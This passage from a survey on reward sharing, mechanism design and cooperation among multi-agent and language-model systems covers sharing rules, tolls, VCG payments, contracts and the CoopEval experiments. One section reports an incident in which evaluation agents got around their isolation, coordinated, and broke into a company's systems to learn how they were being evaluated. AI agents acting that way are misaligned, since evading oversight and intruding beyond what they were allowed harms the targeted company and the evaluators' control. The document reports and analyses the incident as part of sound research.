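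A four-turn workflow reached 0.46 and a three-agent chain only 0.16, so chain length is not the whole explanation. In the ten-agent chain, the first agent's choice of message barely changed the final score, so the method had little to detect.

A re-run also has to restore everything that could affect the outcome. C3's credit is unbiased only if the system records or redraws every relevant input, including tool results and memory contents. If an agent changed something outside the system, such as a file on another company's server, restoring the team's messages does not undo the change, and the re-run no longer shows what would have happened.

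## Reward-sharing rules with a guaranteed minimum result

Under a difference utility, no agent gains from a change that lowers W, but the agents can still settle into an equilibrium where W is far below its maximum. A designer who cannot choose which equilibrium the agents reach may want a rule whose worst equilibrium is as good as possible. In tasks known as covering problems, the best such rule uses neither W nor the agents' exact contributions to W as their rewards.

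In a covering problem, each agent picks one resource from those its capabilities allow. Resource r has value vᵣ, and W is the total value of the resources that at least one agent picks. *Multiagent Coverage Problems* (Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden, 2017) gives the example of drones that monitor the edge of a wildfire. A second drone watching the same stretch adds nothing to W.

A sharing rule f gives each agent on resource r a reward of vᵣ f(j), where vᵣ is the resource's value and j is the number of agents on it. The designer fixes f(1), f(2) and so on before knowing the agents, their options or the values of the resources. An agent using the rule needs to know only the values of the resources it could pick and how many agents are on each.

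### Three sharing rules

- **Marginal contribution** pays the full value to an agent that is alone on a resource and nothing to agents that share one. It is the difference utility with "pick nothing" as the default action.
- **Equal shares** pay each of j agents 1/j of the value. In a covering problem these are the Shapley values, and no other rule of this form makes the agents' rewards always add up to W.
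- **The optimised rule**, which Martin Gairing published in 2009, is f(j) = (j − 1)! × [1/j! + 1/(j + 1)! + …] / (e − 1). It pays each agent 1, 0.42, 0.25 or 0.18 of the value when one, two, three or four agents share a resource.

A rule's guarantee is its price of anarchy over all covering problems. With no limit on the number of agents, the guarantee is 1/2 for marginal contribution and for equal shares, and 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, for the optimised rule. Gairing proved that no sharing rule has a higher guarantee. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that even a centralised polynomial-time algorithm cannot guarantee more than 1 − 1/e unless P = NP.

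A small example shows how the rules differ. Agent 1 can pick resource A or B, each worth 1. Agent 2 can pick A or a worthless resource C. W reaches its maximum of 2 when agent 1 picks B and agent 2 picks A.

Under marginal contribution, it is an equilibrium for agent 1 to choose A and agent 2 to choose C, which gives W = 1. Neither agent gains by moving, because agent 1 gets 1 on either A or B, and agent 2 would get nothing for joining A. Under the optimised rule, agent 2 gets 0.42 for joining A, so it joins. This cuts agent 1's reward from 1 to 0.42, so agent 1 moves to B, and W rises to 2.

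Agent 2's move from C to A does not change W, so no factored utility can reward it. This includes the team reward, whose guarantee is also 1/2. The optimised rule, which is not factored, rewards agent 2 for duplicating agent 1's work, and the crowding leads agent 1 to move to a resource that no agent was covering.

The optimised rule also has a worst case. Suppose C is worth 0.418 and starts a long chain of resources, each worth 0.418 times the one before. A third agent can pick C or the next resource, worth 0.175, a fourth can pick that resource or the one after it, worth 0.073, and so on. If agent 1 is on A and everyone else is on the less valuable of their two options, W is 1 + 0.418 + 0.175 + … ≈ 1.718. Agent 2 gets 0.418 from C and would get the same from sharing A, and the agents after it face the same tie, so nobody gains by moving. If agent 1 went to B and all the others switched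 to their more valuable options, W would be about 2.718. The ratio is 0.632, which equals the guarantee.

### Finding the best rule by linear programming

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018) show in the first part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation* how to compute the best rule for a wider class of problems, in which a resource r with j agents on it contributes vᵣ w(j) to W. Covering problems are the special case where w(0) = 0 and w(j) = 1 for j ≥ 1.

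To compare an equilibrium with the best joint action, count the agents on each resource. Say that a agents use it only at the equilibrium, b agents use it only in the best joint action, and x agents use it in both. At the equilibrium, no agent gains by switching alone to its part of the best joint action. Adding up these conditions for all agents gives

Σ vᵣ [a f(a + x) − b f(a + x + 1)] ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the resources. Now suppose that a rule f and a number μ satisfy

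w(b + x) − μ w(a + x) + a f(a + x) − b f(a + x + 1) ≤ 0

for every possible a, b and x. Multiply this by vᵣ and add it up over the resources. The terms with f sum to at least 0, so the best W is at most μ times the W at the equilibrium, and the rule guarantees 1/μ. (This is a version of the smoothness argument.)

The unknowns are μ and the n shares f(1) to f(n), where n is the largest possible number of agents. They all enter the conditions linearly, so a linear program can find the rule with the smallest μ. Paccagnan and colleagues prove that the resulting guarantee is exact.

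In a covering problem where at most k agents can share a resource, with f(1) = 1 and shares that never rise with crowding, the conditions reduce to

j f(j) − f(j + 1) ≤ μ − 1 for every j below k, and (k − 1) f(k) ≤ μ − 1

A guarantee of 2/3 would need μ = 1.5. The first condition then requires f(2) to be at least 0.5. If k = 2, the last condition limits f(2) to at most 0.5, so equal shares are the best rule for two agents. If k = 3, f(3) must also be at least 0.5, but the last condition limits it to 0.25, so 2/3 cannot be guaranteed. The best guarantee for k = 3 is 7/11, or about 0.636, and it falls towards 0.632 as k grows.

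Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of the same work, apply the program to vehicles that each try to reach a target and succeed with probability p. A second vehicle now adds something, but less than the first. They computed the guarantees for ten vehicles with p = 0.8 and then searched 100,000 random problems for the worst equilibrium:

| Rule | Guarantee | Lowest ratio found |
|---|---|---|
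| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal shares | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised for this problem | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised rule also did better across most of the distribution, although it was optimised only for the worst case. Chandan and colleagues found a similar advantage for 100,000 randomly drawn functions w, all with diminishing returns. On average, the best rule's guarantee was about 1.14 times the guarantee when every agent receives W.

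With diminishing returns, a designer can use an explicit formula instead of the program. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) gives one that guarantees at least 1 − c/e of the optimal global utility. The curvature c is 0 if every extra agent adds as much as the first and 1 if the last agent adds nothing, as in a covering problem.

Paccagnan and Marden prove that equal shares have the best possible guarantee, n/w(n), when returns are increasing, meaning that each extra agent on a resource adds more than the one before. This guarantee can be very low, because the agents may stay spread out when they should combine. For example, if ten agents together produce 100 times what one produces alone, the guarantee is 10/100, or 0.1.

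All these guarantees apply to agents that reach an equilibrium. As in congestion games with taxes, they also apply to agents that learn with low regret, even if those agents never settle. These rules produce congestion games, so agents that take turns picking their best option eventually reach an equilibrium. Finding one can be computationally hard in general, but it is easy when each agent picks a single resource. In Paccagnan and Marden's simulations of 100 network nodes choosing which of 1,000 data items to store, nodes that took turns reached an equilibrium in at most 11 rounds.

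### What the best equilibrium loses

Rewarding agents for sharing a resource can draw them away from useful work. Suppose agent 1 can pick only A, worth 1, and agent 2 can pick either A or a resource D worth 0.4. Under marginal contribution, agent 2 picks D and W is 1.4. Under the optimised rule, agent 2 gets 0.42 for sharing A and 0.4 for D, so it picks A, and the only equilibrium has W = 1.

The loss can be larger with more agents. If one agent can pick only A and j − 1 others each have a private alternative worth slightly less than f(j), they all crowd onto A. The best W is then close to 1 + (j − 1) f(j), while the only equilibrium gives 1. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that this is the worst case for any rule whose shares never rise with crowding, so the guarantee for the best equilibrium is the smallest value of

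1 / [1 + (j − 1) f(j)]

over all j. This is the price of stability for the class. The table compares the rules when any number of agents can share a resource, and adds a compromise that their formulas produce:

| Rule | Shares for 1, 2, 3 and 4 agents | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Compromise | 1, 0.33, 0, 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
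| Optimised | 1, 0.42, 0.25, 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Equal shares | 1, 0.50, 0.33, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Equal shares are a poor choice here because the compromise and the optimised rule have better guarantees for both the best and the worst equilibrium. Among the other three rules, the guarantee for the best equilibrium falls as the guarantee for the worst rises. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind avoids this trade-off. The optimised rule guarantees 0.63 in the worst equilibrium, compared with 0.60 for the compromise, but its guarantee for the best equilibrium is 0.12 lower, so the compromise may be more attractive. If the designer can use a learning method that leads agents to the best equilibrium, marginal contribution is the better choice.

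A second scheme from Ramaswamy and colleagues removes the trade-off by giving agents more information. Each agent compares the most valuable resource it could cover that no other agent is covering with the most valuable uncovered resource that some agent could reach if this agent set off a chain of moves. If the second resource is worth more, the agent uses the optimised rule. Otherwise, it uses marginal contribution.

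In the example with A, B and C, agent 2 sees that joining A could push agent 1 to B, so it uses the optimised rule and joins A. In the example with D, no chain of moves leads to anything uncovered, so agent 2 uses marginal contribution and stays on D. This scheme guarantees at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum at the worst equilibrium and the full optimum at the best one.

### Agents that move between states

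In a Markov game, an agent's action also affects which resources it can cover later. Zhang and colleagues proved a bound for separate transitions, where each agent affects only its own part of the state. This bound extends the one-step guarantees to agents that move around a grid and cover nearby squares. If each agent's policy depends only on its own position, the guarantee for the total over all steps is 1/2 under marginal contribution or a team reward, and 1 − 1/e under the optimised rule.

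The benchmark is the best joint policy under the same restriction, so a planner who could see every agent's position might do better than the benchmark. In the grid experiment, all three reward designs reached about the same W, so the higher guarantee made no visible difference.

The proof considers one agent switching alone to its part of the best joint policy. With separate transitions, the switch changes only that agent's path, so the one-step inequality applies at every step, with the agent in its new position and the others in their old ones. With joint transitions, the switch can also change the others' paths, and the group may then pass through states that occur neither at the equilibrium nor under the best joint policy.

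In that case, there may be no sharing rule that helps. Suppose two agents can each collect a private item worth 1 or push a gate, which opens only if both push. If it opens, each can collect a private item worth 50 at the next step. If both collect the small items, W = 2. This is an equilibrium because an agent that switched to pushing would lose 1 and the gate would stay shut. If both push, they can reach the best W, which is 100. The agents never share a resource, so each gets the same reward under marginal contribution, equal shares and the optimised rule. Each step taken separately has no loss, but this equilibrium of the whole game reaches only 2% of the best W.

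The problem is milder when no single agent has much influence on the next state. D'Andrea and Light (2026), in *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study games where the next state depends on a weighted sum of all agents' actions, as in traffic routing or the use of a common resource. If the agents have equal weight, each one's influence is inversely proportional to their number. D'Andrea and Light derive welfare guarantees for a kind of equilibrium that two common types of learning algorithm approach over time, even if the agents' policies never settle. But their benchmark is the best one-step welfare in the states the agents visit, so two agents that never open the gate would score perfectly.

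### Agents that see only some of the others

The sharing rules also assume that an agent knows how many others are on each resource it could pick. In the example with A, B and C, suppose neither agent can see the other. A and B look equally good to agent 1, so it may pick A. Agent 2 also picks A, and W is 1 instead of 2. Each agent expects the full value because it believes it is alone, so changing the shares for two or more agents doesn't affect their choices.

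Grimsman, Brown and Marden (2022), in *Valid Utility Games with Information Sharing Constraints*, measure how quickly guarantees fall as agents observe fewer of the others, when each agent treats those it can't observe as absent. They assume that W has diminishing returns, that each agent's utility is at least its marginal contribution, and that the utilities sum to at most W. All the sharing rules in the table above meet these conditions in covering problems.

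The guarantee for this class of utilities is 1/(1 + τ), where τ is the number of information groups. Agents belong to the same group if they see one another and the same outsiders. If every agent sees every other, there is one group and the guarantee is 1/2. Four agents have twelve one-way links, and removing three of them can leave every agent in its own group, which lowers the guarantee to 1/5. With n agents, it can fall to 1/(n + 1).

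Guarantees are better when an agent's utility never rises as it sees more of the other agents. This holds for marginal contribution and for any sharing rule whose shares never rise with crowding. The guarantee is then at least 1/(1 + m), where m is roughly the size of the largest set of agents in which no two see each other. For the four agents with three missing links, m is 2, so the guarantee is at least 1/3.

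Better utilities can recover only part of the loss. If no two of m agents are linked in either direction, they may all pick the same resource even though each has another it values equally. Grimsman and colleagues use this case to prove that no choice of utilities can guarantee more than 1/m of the optimal global utility.

The lower bound can be far too low, though. If n agents choose in a fixed order and each sees only the earlier choices, no two agents see each other's choices, so the bound is 1/(n + 1). Yet Grimsman and colleagues cite a proof that marginal contribution guarantees 1/2 in this case for any number of agents.

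## Tolls, contracts and reward transfers for agents with their own interests

Drivers, firms and AI agents that work for different owners already have their own utilities, so a designer cannot simply give them a difference utility. But the designer can charge or pay them, change the rules under which they interact, or let them make binding agreements with each other.

### A toll on Pigou's narrow road

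When Pigou's thousand drivers all take the narrow road, they spend a total of 1,000 minutes travelling. They would spend 750 if half of them took each road. With 500 drivers on the narrow road, each one delays the 499 others by a thousandth of a minute, or about half a minute in total. A toll that charges drivers for this delay should therefore be worth half a minute.

To check this, let the toll be worth τ minutes. Drivers leave the narrow road until both roads cost them the same:

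x/1000 + τ = 1, so x = 1000(1 − τ)

The total travel time is then

x²/1000 + (1000 − x) = 1000(1 − τ + τ²)

which is lowest at τ = 1/2, where 500 drivers use each road and the total is 750. The toll does not have to be exact to be useful. At a quarter or three quarters of a minute, the total is 812.5, which still removes three quarters of the loss. A toll worth a full minute empties the narrow road and brings the total back to 1,000.

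At the best toll, a driver on the narrow road spends half a minute driving and pays a toll worth another half minute, while a driver on the wide road spends a full minute. Nobody is better off than before the toll until the operator returns the revenue, which is worth 250 minutes in total. An equal refund gives each driver the equivalent of a quarter of a minute and doesn't affect which road they choose.

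A fee works in the shared store too. At γ = 0.6, suppose each Take carries a fee t. If the other agent takes, taking is worth 2 − t and restraining is worth 1.43, so restraint is better when t is above 0.57. If the other agent restrains, t only has to exceed 0.25. A fee of 0.6 therefore makes both agents restrain. But the designer has to know the discount factor. At γ = 0.4, emptying the store is best, and a fee of 0.8 would reduce W from 4 to 3.33 by making both agents restrain.

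A designer without such a model can try to learn the payments. In *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018), a planning agent promotes cooperation among learners whose policies it cannot see, and in some games cooperation continues after the planner stops. The store example suggests that whether it continues depends on γ. At γ = 0.9, mutual restraint is an equilibrium even without a fee, so agents that have reached it have no reason to leave, but at γ = 0.6 they would go back to taking.

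### Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payments

Often only the agents know how much an outcome is worth to them, and they may lie if the designer asks. Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments remove the reason to lie. William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed them between 1961 and 1973.

Suppose a server has a morning slot and an afternoon slot. Agent 1 needs both and values the pair at 10. Agent 2 needs only the morning, which it values at 8, and agent 3 needs only the afternoon, which it values at 6. The procedure has four steps:

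1. Each agent reports its values.
2. The designer chooses the allocation with the highest total reported value. Here, agents 2 and 3 get the slots, because 8 + 6 is more than 10.
3. For each agent, the designer works out the highest total the others could have had without it.
4. The agent pays that amount minus the total the others have now.

| Agent | Others' best total without it | Others' total now | Payment | Net gain |
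|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

Each agent pays for the harm that its presence does to the others. Write x for the chosen allocation and vᵢ(x) for its value to agent i. The agent's net gain is

vᵢ(x) + (others' reported value of x) − (others' best total without i)

The last term does not depend on agent i's report, so the agent wants the designer to maximise the sum of the first two terms, which the designer does if the agent reports truthfully. (The difference utility has the same form.) For example, agent 2 gets the morning slot and pays 4 with any report above 4, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. If it reports less than 4, it loses the slot and a net gain of 4. Truthful reporting is best for each agent whatever the others report, and if everyone is truthful, the allocation has the highest possible total value.

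This result requires each agent to know its own values, and those values must not depend on what other agents know. If the morning slot is worth something to agent 2 only when a data set is accurate, and only agent 3 has checked the data set, agent 2 cannot report a reliable value. The reports can also be very long, since with 20 slots an agent might have a separate value for each of more than a million combinations. The designer must then find the exact best allocation.

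VCG also restricts the choice of W. *Auto-Aligning Multiagent Incentives with Global Objectives* (Kwon, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) cites a theorem that Kevin Roberts proved in 1979. The theorem implies that if agents can have any values over three or more outcomes, truthful reporting can be guaranteed only when W is a weighted sum of their utilities, plus any fixed bonuses for particular outcomes. This rules out using the agents' minimum utility as W.

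The payments do not balance either. In the server example they add up to 6, and returning them to the agents can bring back the incentive to lie. If each agent got a third of the total, agent 1 could report 13 instead of 10. It would still lose, but the others' payments would rise to 7 and 5, increasing its refund from 2 to 4.

Under VCG, the designer has to add money to a trade. If a seller values an item at 4 and a buyer values it at 10, the buyer pays 4 and the seller receives 10, so the designer adds 6. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no voluntary scheme, VCG or otherwise, brings about every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy when it is uncertain whether the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

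Finally, a group of agents can gain by misreporting together, even though truthful reporting is best for an agent acting alone. Suppose agents 2 and 3 each value their slot at only 3, so that agent 1 should win. If both report 10, they win, and each pays 10 − 10 = 0. W falls from 10 to 6. A single agent that valued the two slots at 6 in total could do the same by registering under two names, which is easy for software that anyone can copy.

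### The smallest share of reward to exchange

Agents can also change one another's incentives without a designer's money. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, study agents that each keep a share s of their future reward and divide the rest equally among the others. With n agents, agent i then receives

rᵢ′ = s rᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

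The aim is to find the largest share s of its own reward that each agent can keep while cooperation is still its best choice whatever the others do. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains 1 by defecting and gives the other agent 3 by cooperating. If each agent gives the other the remaining 1 − s of its reward, it gains s by defecting and gets back 3(1 − s) by cooperating. Cooperation is at least as good if s ≤ 3/4, so each agent has to give away at least a quarter of its reward.

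By the same calculation, the largest share s that an agent can keep in the shared store is γ, for any γ of at least 1/2. At γ = 0.6, if both agents take, each gains 0.57 by taking and the other loses 0.86 as a result. Restraint is therefore at least as good when 0.57s ≤ 0.86(1 − s), or s ≤ 0.6. (If the other agent restrains itself, s only has to be at most 0.75.) At γ = 0.9, giving away a tenth is enough.

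The share of its reward that each agent can keep can fall quickly as the group grows. If cooperating still creates 3 in total but spreads it over all the other agents, each agent in a group of n can keep 3/(n + 2) of its reward, which is 3/5 with three agents and 1/4 with ten. But if each agent's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, targeted transfers let each agent keep 3/4, however large the group is. Each agent passes the remaining quarter to the one agent whose cooperation it depends on.

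*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* extends this to agents that learn in games with many steps. The experiment first trained seven agents to pursue their own rewards, then gradually lowered the share they kept. In Commons Harvest, overpicking destroys the apple supply. In Clean Up, apples grow only if some agents spend time cleaning a river. The table shows the group's total reward, averaged over five training runs:

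| Share kept | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 208 | – |
| 0.33 | 295 | 3,646 |
| 0.29 | 540 | 4,173 |
| 0.25 | 510 | 4,613 |
| 0.22 | 524 | 4,289 |
| 0.18 | – | 4,313 |

The estimated threshold is between 0.29 and 0.33 in Commons Harvest and between 0.25 and 0.29 in Clean Up, so the agents had to give away roughly 70% of their rewards. In one Clean Up run, an agent cleaned full-time and picked no apples, so its only reward was its share of the others' rewards.

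These thresholds apply to agents that have already learned to be selfish. Agents that had only trained alone also learned to cooperate when they kept slightly more of their reward. In both games, keeping the threshold share gave better results than a full team reward, possibly because a reward that depends more on an agent's own actions is easier to learn from.

### Learned loss-sharing

An earlier method, D3C, which Ian Gemp and colleagues published in 2022, lets agents learn whom to share with and how much. Each agent adjusts how much of its loss it passes to each of the others to try to lower the price of anarchy. A penalty discourages large departures from the original losses. Willis and colleagues object that this compromise can leave some of the loss in place, and that a low price of anarchy does not help agents choose between equally good equilibria.

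Kwon and colleagues adapted D3C in 2023 to pursue any global objective, and asked which ones sharing can reach. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents chooses a level of cooperation xᵢ between 0 and 1 and has the loss

ℓᵢ = xᵢ² + (xⱼ − 1)²

where j is the other agent. Both choose 0 if they count only their own losses, and each loses 1. If they split all losses equally, both choose 1/2 and each loses 1/2.

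A designer could not get one agent to 0.8 and the other to 0.2 this way. To make agent 1 cooperate more, agent 2 has to pass on more of its loss, but it then counts less of that loss itself and has less reason to hold back. Kwon and colleagues prove that every pair of levels can be reached if agents can also discard part of a loss. In a team game, sharing losses has no effect, because a weighted average of identical losses is the same loss.

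They also tried the method on four drivers in a network with Braess's paradox, where a new road raises the average journey from 65 to 80 minutes. Agents trained to reduce both travel time and inequality had shorter journeys than agents trained on travel time alone. The effect of sharing therefore depends on the learning process and on which equilibria exist.

### Binding contracts

A contract can attach payments to particular actions instead of sharing all rewards. In the store at γ = 0.6, suppose both agents sign a contract that makes each pay the other t every time it chooses Take. Any t above 0.4 makes restraint the better choice in every case. This threshold is lower than the fee of 0.57 because an agent that restrains now also collects the payment. If both restrain, neither pays and each gets 2.5 instead of 2, so both have a reason to sign.

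Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced payments of this kind to multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2022. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some kinds of contract exclude every equilibrium with a suboptimal total payoff, but may divide the gains very unequally. It also cites a proof that one-sided promises of payment do not produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so the requirement that both agents accept the contract matters.

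The disadvantage of contracts is that someone has to write them. A full contract for a Markov game specifies a payment for every joint action in every state, whereas reward exchange needs one number.

### CoopEval's comparison of mechanisms

Recent language models mostly defect in one-off social dilemmas when nothing discourages it. Tewolde and colleagues tested which additions to the game change this. Six models from 2024 and 2025 played one another in four dilemmas, and each tried to maximise its own points:

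- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0.
- **Traveller's dilemma.** Each player gains by naming a number just below the other's. Here the numbers run from 2 to 5, and the player with the higher one loses 2 instead of 1.
- **Trust game.** If the first player invests and the second shares the return, each gets 10. If the second keeps it all, they get 0 and 20. Both get 4 if neither cooperates.
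- **Public goods game.** Three players each keep or contribute 1 unit. Every contributed unit pays all three players 1/2.

The mechanisms leave the original actions available and create no extra points. With **repetition**, the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round and see the last three rounds. With **reputation**, players change partners and see how each new partner behaved before. In the fuller version, they also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

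With **mediation**, players can let a third party choose for them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does, so delegating is never worse than playing directly. With **contracts**, players agree on payments for particular actions. If any defector must pay the other player 2, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

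The scores below are averages over the four games, scaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller history | 0.23 | not tested |
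| Reputation, own history only | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Every mechanism helped, and contracts helped most. Selection also favoured cooperation when a mechanism was in place, but without one it removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated. Contracts' lead over mediation is less certain than the gap between either of them and reputation, and it disappeared after selection.

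Theory would not have predicted these differences. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, mediation, contracts and the fuller version of reputation can all make full cooperation an equilibrium, provided that, for repetition and reputation, further rounds are likely enough. But universal defection remains an equilibrium too, so the outcome still depends on which equilibrium the models reach.

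Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that contracts and mediators outperformed reputation because they make the consequences of a choice explicit, while a reputation has to be interpreted. The data give this some support. More history made reputation less effective, and models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde warns that the ranking applies only to these implementations. A reputation system with an agreed rule for judging past behaviour might do better.

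Contracts also produced unequal results. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have scored under full cooperation, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, partly because it was sometimes too generous.

### Actions that a contract cannot cover

CoopEval's contracts can cover every action in the game. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) examines contracts that cover only part of what a player does. It extends the prisoner's dilemma so that each player chooses both whether to cooperate and how much effort to make, and a contract can depend only on whether the player cooperates.

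Five models played under three instructions: to maximise their own payoff, to maximise the group's total, or neither. The table shows the average efficiency, where 100% is the best total:

| Instruction | No contract | Unenforced contract | Enforced contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff | 0% | 10% | 39% |
| Neither | 9% | 89% | 87% |
| Group's total | 99.5% | 100% | 99.9% |

Enforced contracts helped selfish agents, but efficiency was still about 60 percentage points below what was possible. The agents usually cooperated as agreed but made little effort. In the ordinary game, where a contract could cover everything, the shortfall was only 16 points.

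Huang and colleagues conclude that rules are not enough and that agents must also care about others' welfare. Their theorem supports this less strongly than the experiment does. It proves that self-interested agents lose some welfare under any mechanism, but this follows almost directly from the assumption that, in some situations, no available mechanism makes the best outcome an equilibrium. Making agents care about others also requires control over their utilities, which a designer may not have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a single selfish agent can exploit the others.

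The middle row is more encouraging for designers because models given no instruction to be selfish or generous did about as well with an unenforced contract as with one enforced by code.

In a second experiment, agents shared a fishing pond with a known growth rate. Unenforced agreements raised the total catch, but enforced ones lowered it, because the agents set catch limits far below what the pond could sustain. When an enforced contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12% of rounds. Selfish agents also tried to exceed the limit in 28% of rounds, but the code prevented them.

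### The case for designed institutions

Several papers from 2026 argue that multi-agent systems need designed institutions, meaning lasting rules about who can take part, what they owe one another, who decides disputes and what happens to rule-breakers. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) begins with an incident from July 2026. About 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations were supposed to work in isolation, but found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how they were being evaluated.

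Törnberg argues that aligning each model separately is not enough, because the same agents can produce very different results under different rules. CoopEval supports the claim about rules, since the same six models scored 0.07 without a mechanism and 0.80 with contracts. The incident is more ambiguous evidence, because it shows that agents can develop harmful practices as a group, but also that they got around the evaluation's existing rule of isolation.

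Törnberg's proposals include making access to shared resources depend on contributions, keeping decisions open to appeal, and comparing matched groups of agents under different rules. His example is MoltJournal, a journal he runs for AI researchers, in which submitting a paper uses credits that agents' operators earn from reviews. He describes its rules but gives no results, and notes that credits could encourage superficial reviews or collusion.

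The position paper *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, makes a similar case for agents that share codebases, databases or computing power. It focuses on sanctions without calling for more punishment, and recommends that researchers test whether sanctions are proportionate and reversible and whether cooperation can recover after a breach.

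### Who enforces the rules

Someone has to detect violations of a rule and impose the consequences. *Institutional AI* (2026), which studies language models that compete in a simulated market, argues that a prohibition in a prompt does not bind agents the way an enforced rule does.

Enforcement is harder when violations are difficult to see. In the store at γ = 0.6, the expected fine for each Take must be at least 0.57. If inspectors catch one Take in ten, the fine itself must be at least 5.7. That is twice the most any agent can earn from the store, and a fine does little to deter an agent that cannot pay it. If the agents punish one another instead, enforcement becomes another social dilemma, because punishing lowers the punisher's own reward while everyone benefits from the deterrence.

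Copying makes this worse, because an operator can replace a fined or excluded agent with a new copy that has no record. Törnberg therefore wants identifiable people or organisations to be held responsible, with records kept of what each agent did and which model it ran on. This moves enforcement to courts and companies, which works only if they can trace an agent to its operator.

### Who chooses the global utility

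Most of the mechanisms above raise the utility of the agents that take part, but this can harm others. For example, the mechanisms could help sellers collude at their customers' expense. Tewolde therefore recommends asking who benefits and who is harmed before assuming that more cooperation is safer.

Törnberg argues that people must keep authority over collective goals and acceptable risks, and that those affected must be able to hold whoever exercises it accountable. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want humans to have a say for as long as they bear the consequences. Neither position settles what to do when people disagree. In the store at γ = 0.6, a rule that restrains only one agent raises total utility but lowers the minimum. Experiments can measure both effects, but, as Törnberg points out, they cannot show which objective is legitimate.

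### Agents that can leave

A designer who cannot compel agents to take part has to make joining worthwhile. Willis and colleagues give the example of the game of chicken. A player who expects the other to cooperate can get a payoff of 4 by defecting, but only 3 under an agreement that makes both cooperate, so it would refuse to sign.

In larger groups, an agent may want an agreement to exist without being part of it. In one three-player prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent can gain 1 by defecting or give each of the other two 1.5 by cooperating. If all three sign an agreement to cooperate, each gets 3. If only two sign, they get 1.5 each, which is still more than the 1 they would get if everyone defected, while the third agent defects and gets 4. Each agent therefore prefers to be the one that stays out, and the total falls from 9 to 7 if one does.

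The agents could agree that no contract takes effect unless all three sign. Refusing would then yield 1 instead of 3. But if one agent refuses, the other two still gain by signing a smaller contract between themselves, and an agent that foresees this will not believe the threat. The rule works only if something prevents the other two from making a new agreement.

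## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

Language models mostly defected in CoopEval when nothing rewarded cooperation, but its games had only two or three players. Assistants acting for different users may share a service with hundreds of other assistants. Experiments with larger groups confirm that selfish agents can ruin a shared resource. They also show losses without selfishness, such as when agents crowd onto one option because they all reason alike, or when a team pursues an incomplete goal.

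### Assistants whose users copy success

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes experiments with large groups practical by asking a model for a strategy once instead of querying it every round. The model describes its strategy in words, then turns the description into a program that plays the game. Each prompt specifies one of two attitudes, Selfish or Collective. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each of three games, or 9,216 in total.

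Every game lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated in the previous round:

- In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. Contributions double in value, and all players share the result equally.
- In the collective-risk game, each player keeps one unit or gives it up. If at least half give theirs up, everyone receives 2.
- In the common-pool game, each player takes a full share or half a share of a stock. If everyone takes half, the stock grows back completely. If everyone takes a full share, it is gone for good.

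Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, who each choose a model and an attitude. In each generation, the users' agents play in random groups until everyone has played four games. Each user then looks at one other user, picked at random, and copies that user's model and attitude with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the other user's score minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. This rule favours success only slightly. A user copies an equally successful peer half the time, and a peer who scored 0.1 more 52.5% of the time. The effect builds up over 2,000 generations. A user's model or attitude also occasionally changes at random.

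The table shows averages over the last 100 generations of 100 runs. Welfare efficiency is 0% for the lowest possible total reward and 100% for the highest.

| | Public goods | Collective risk | Common pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare efficiency, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |

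The 23% for collective risk is no better than universal defection, which scores 24% on this scale. (The lowest score there goes to a group that misses the threshold by one contributor and so wastes every contribution.)

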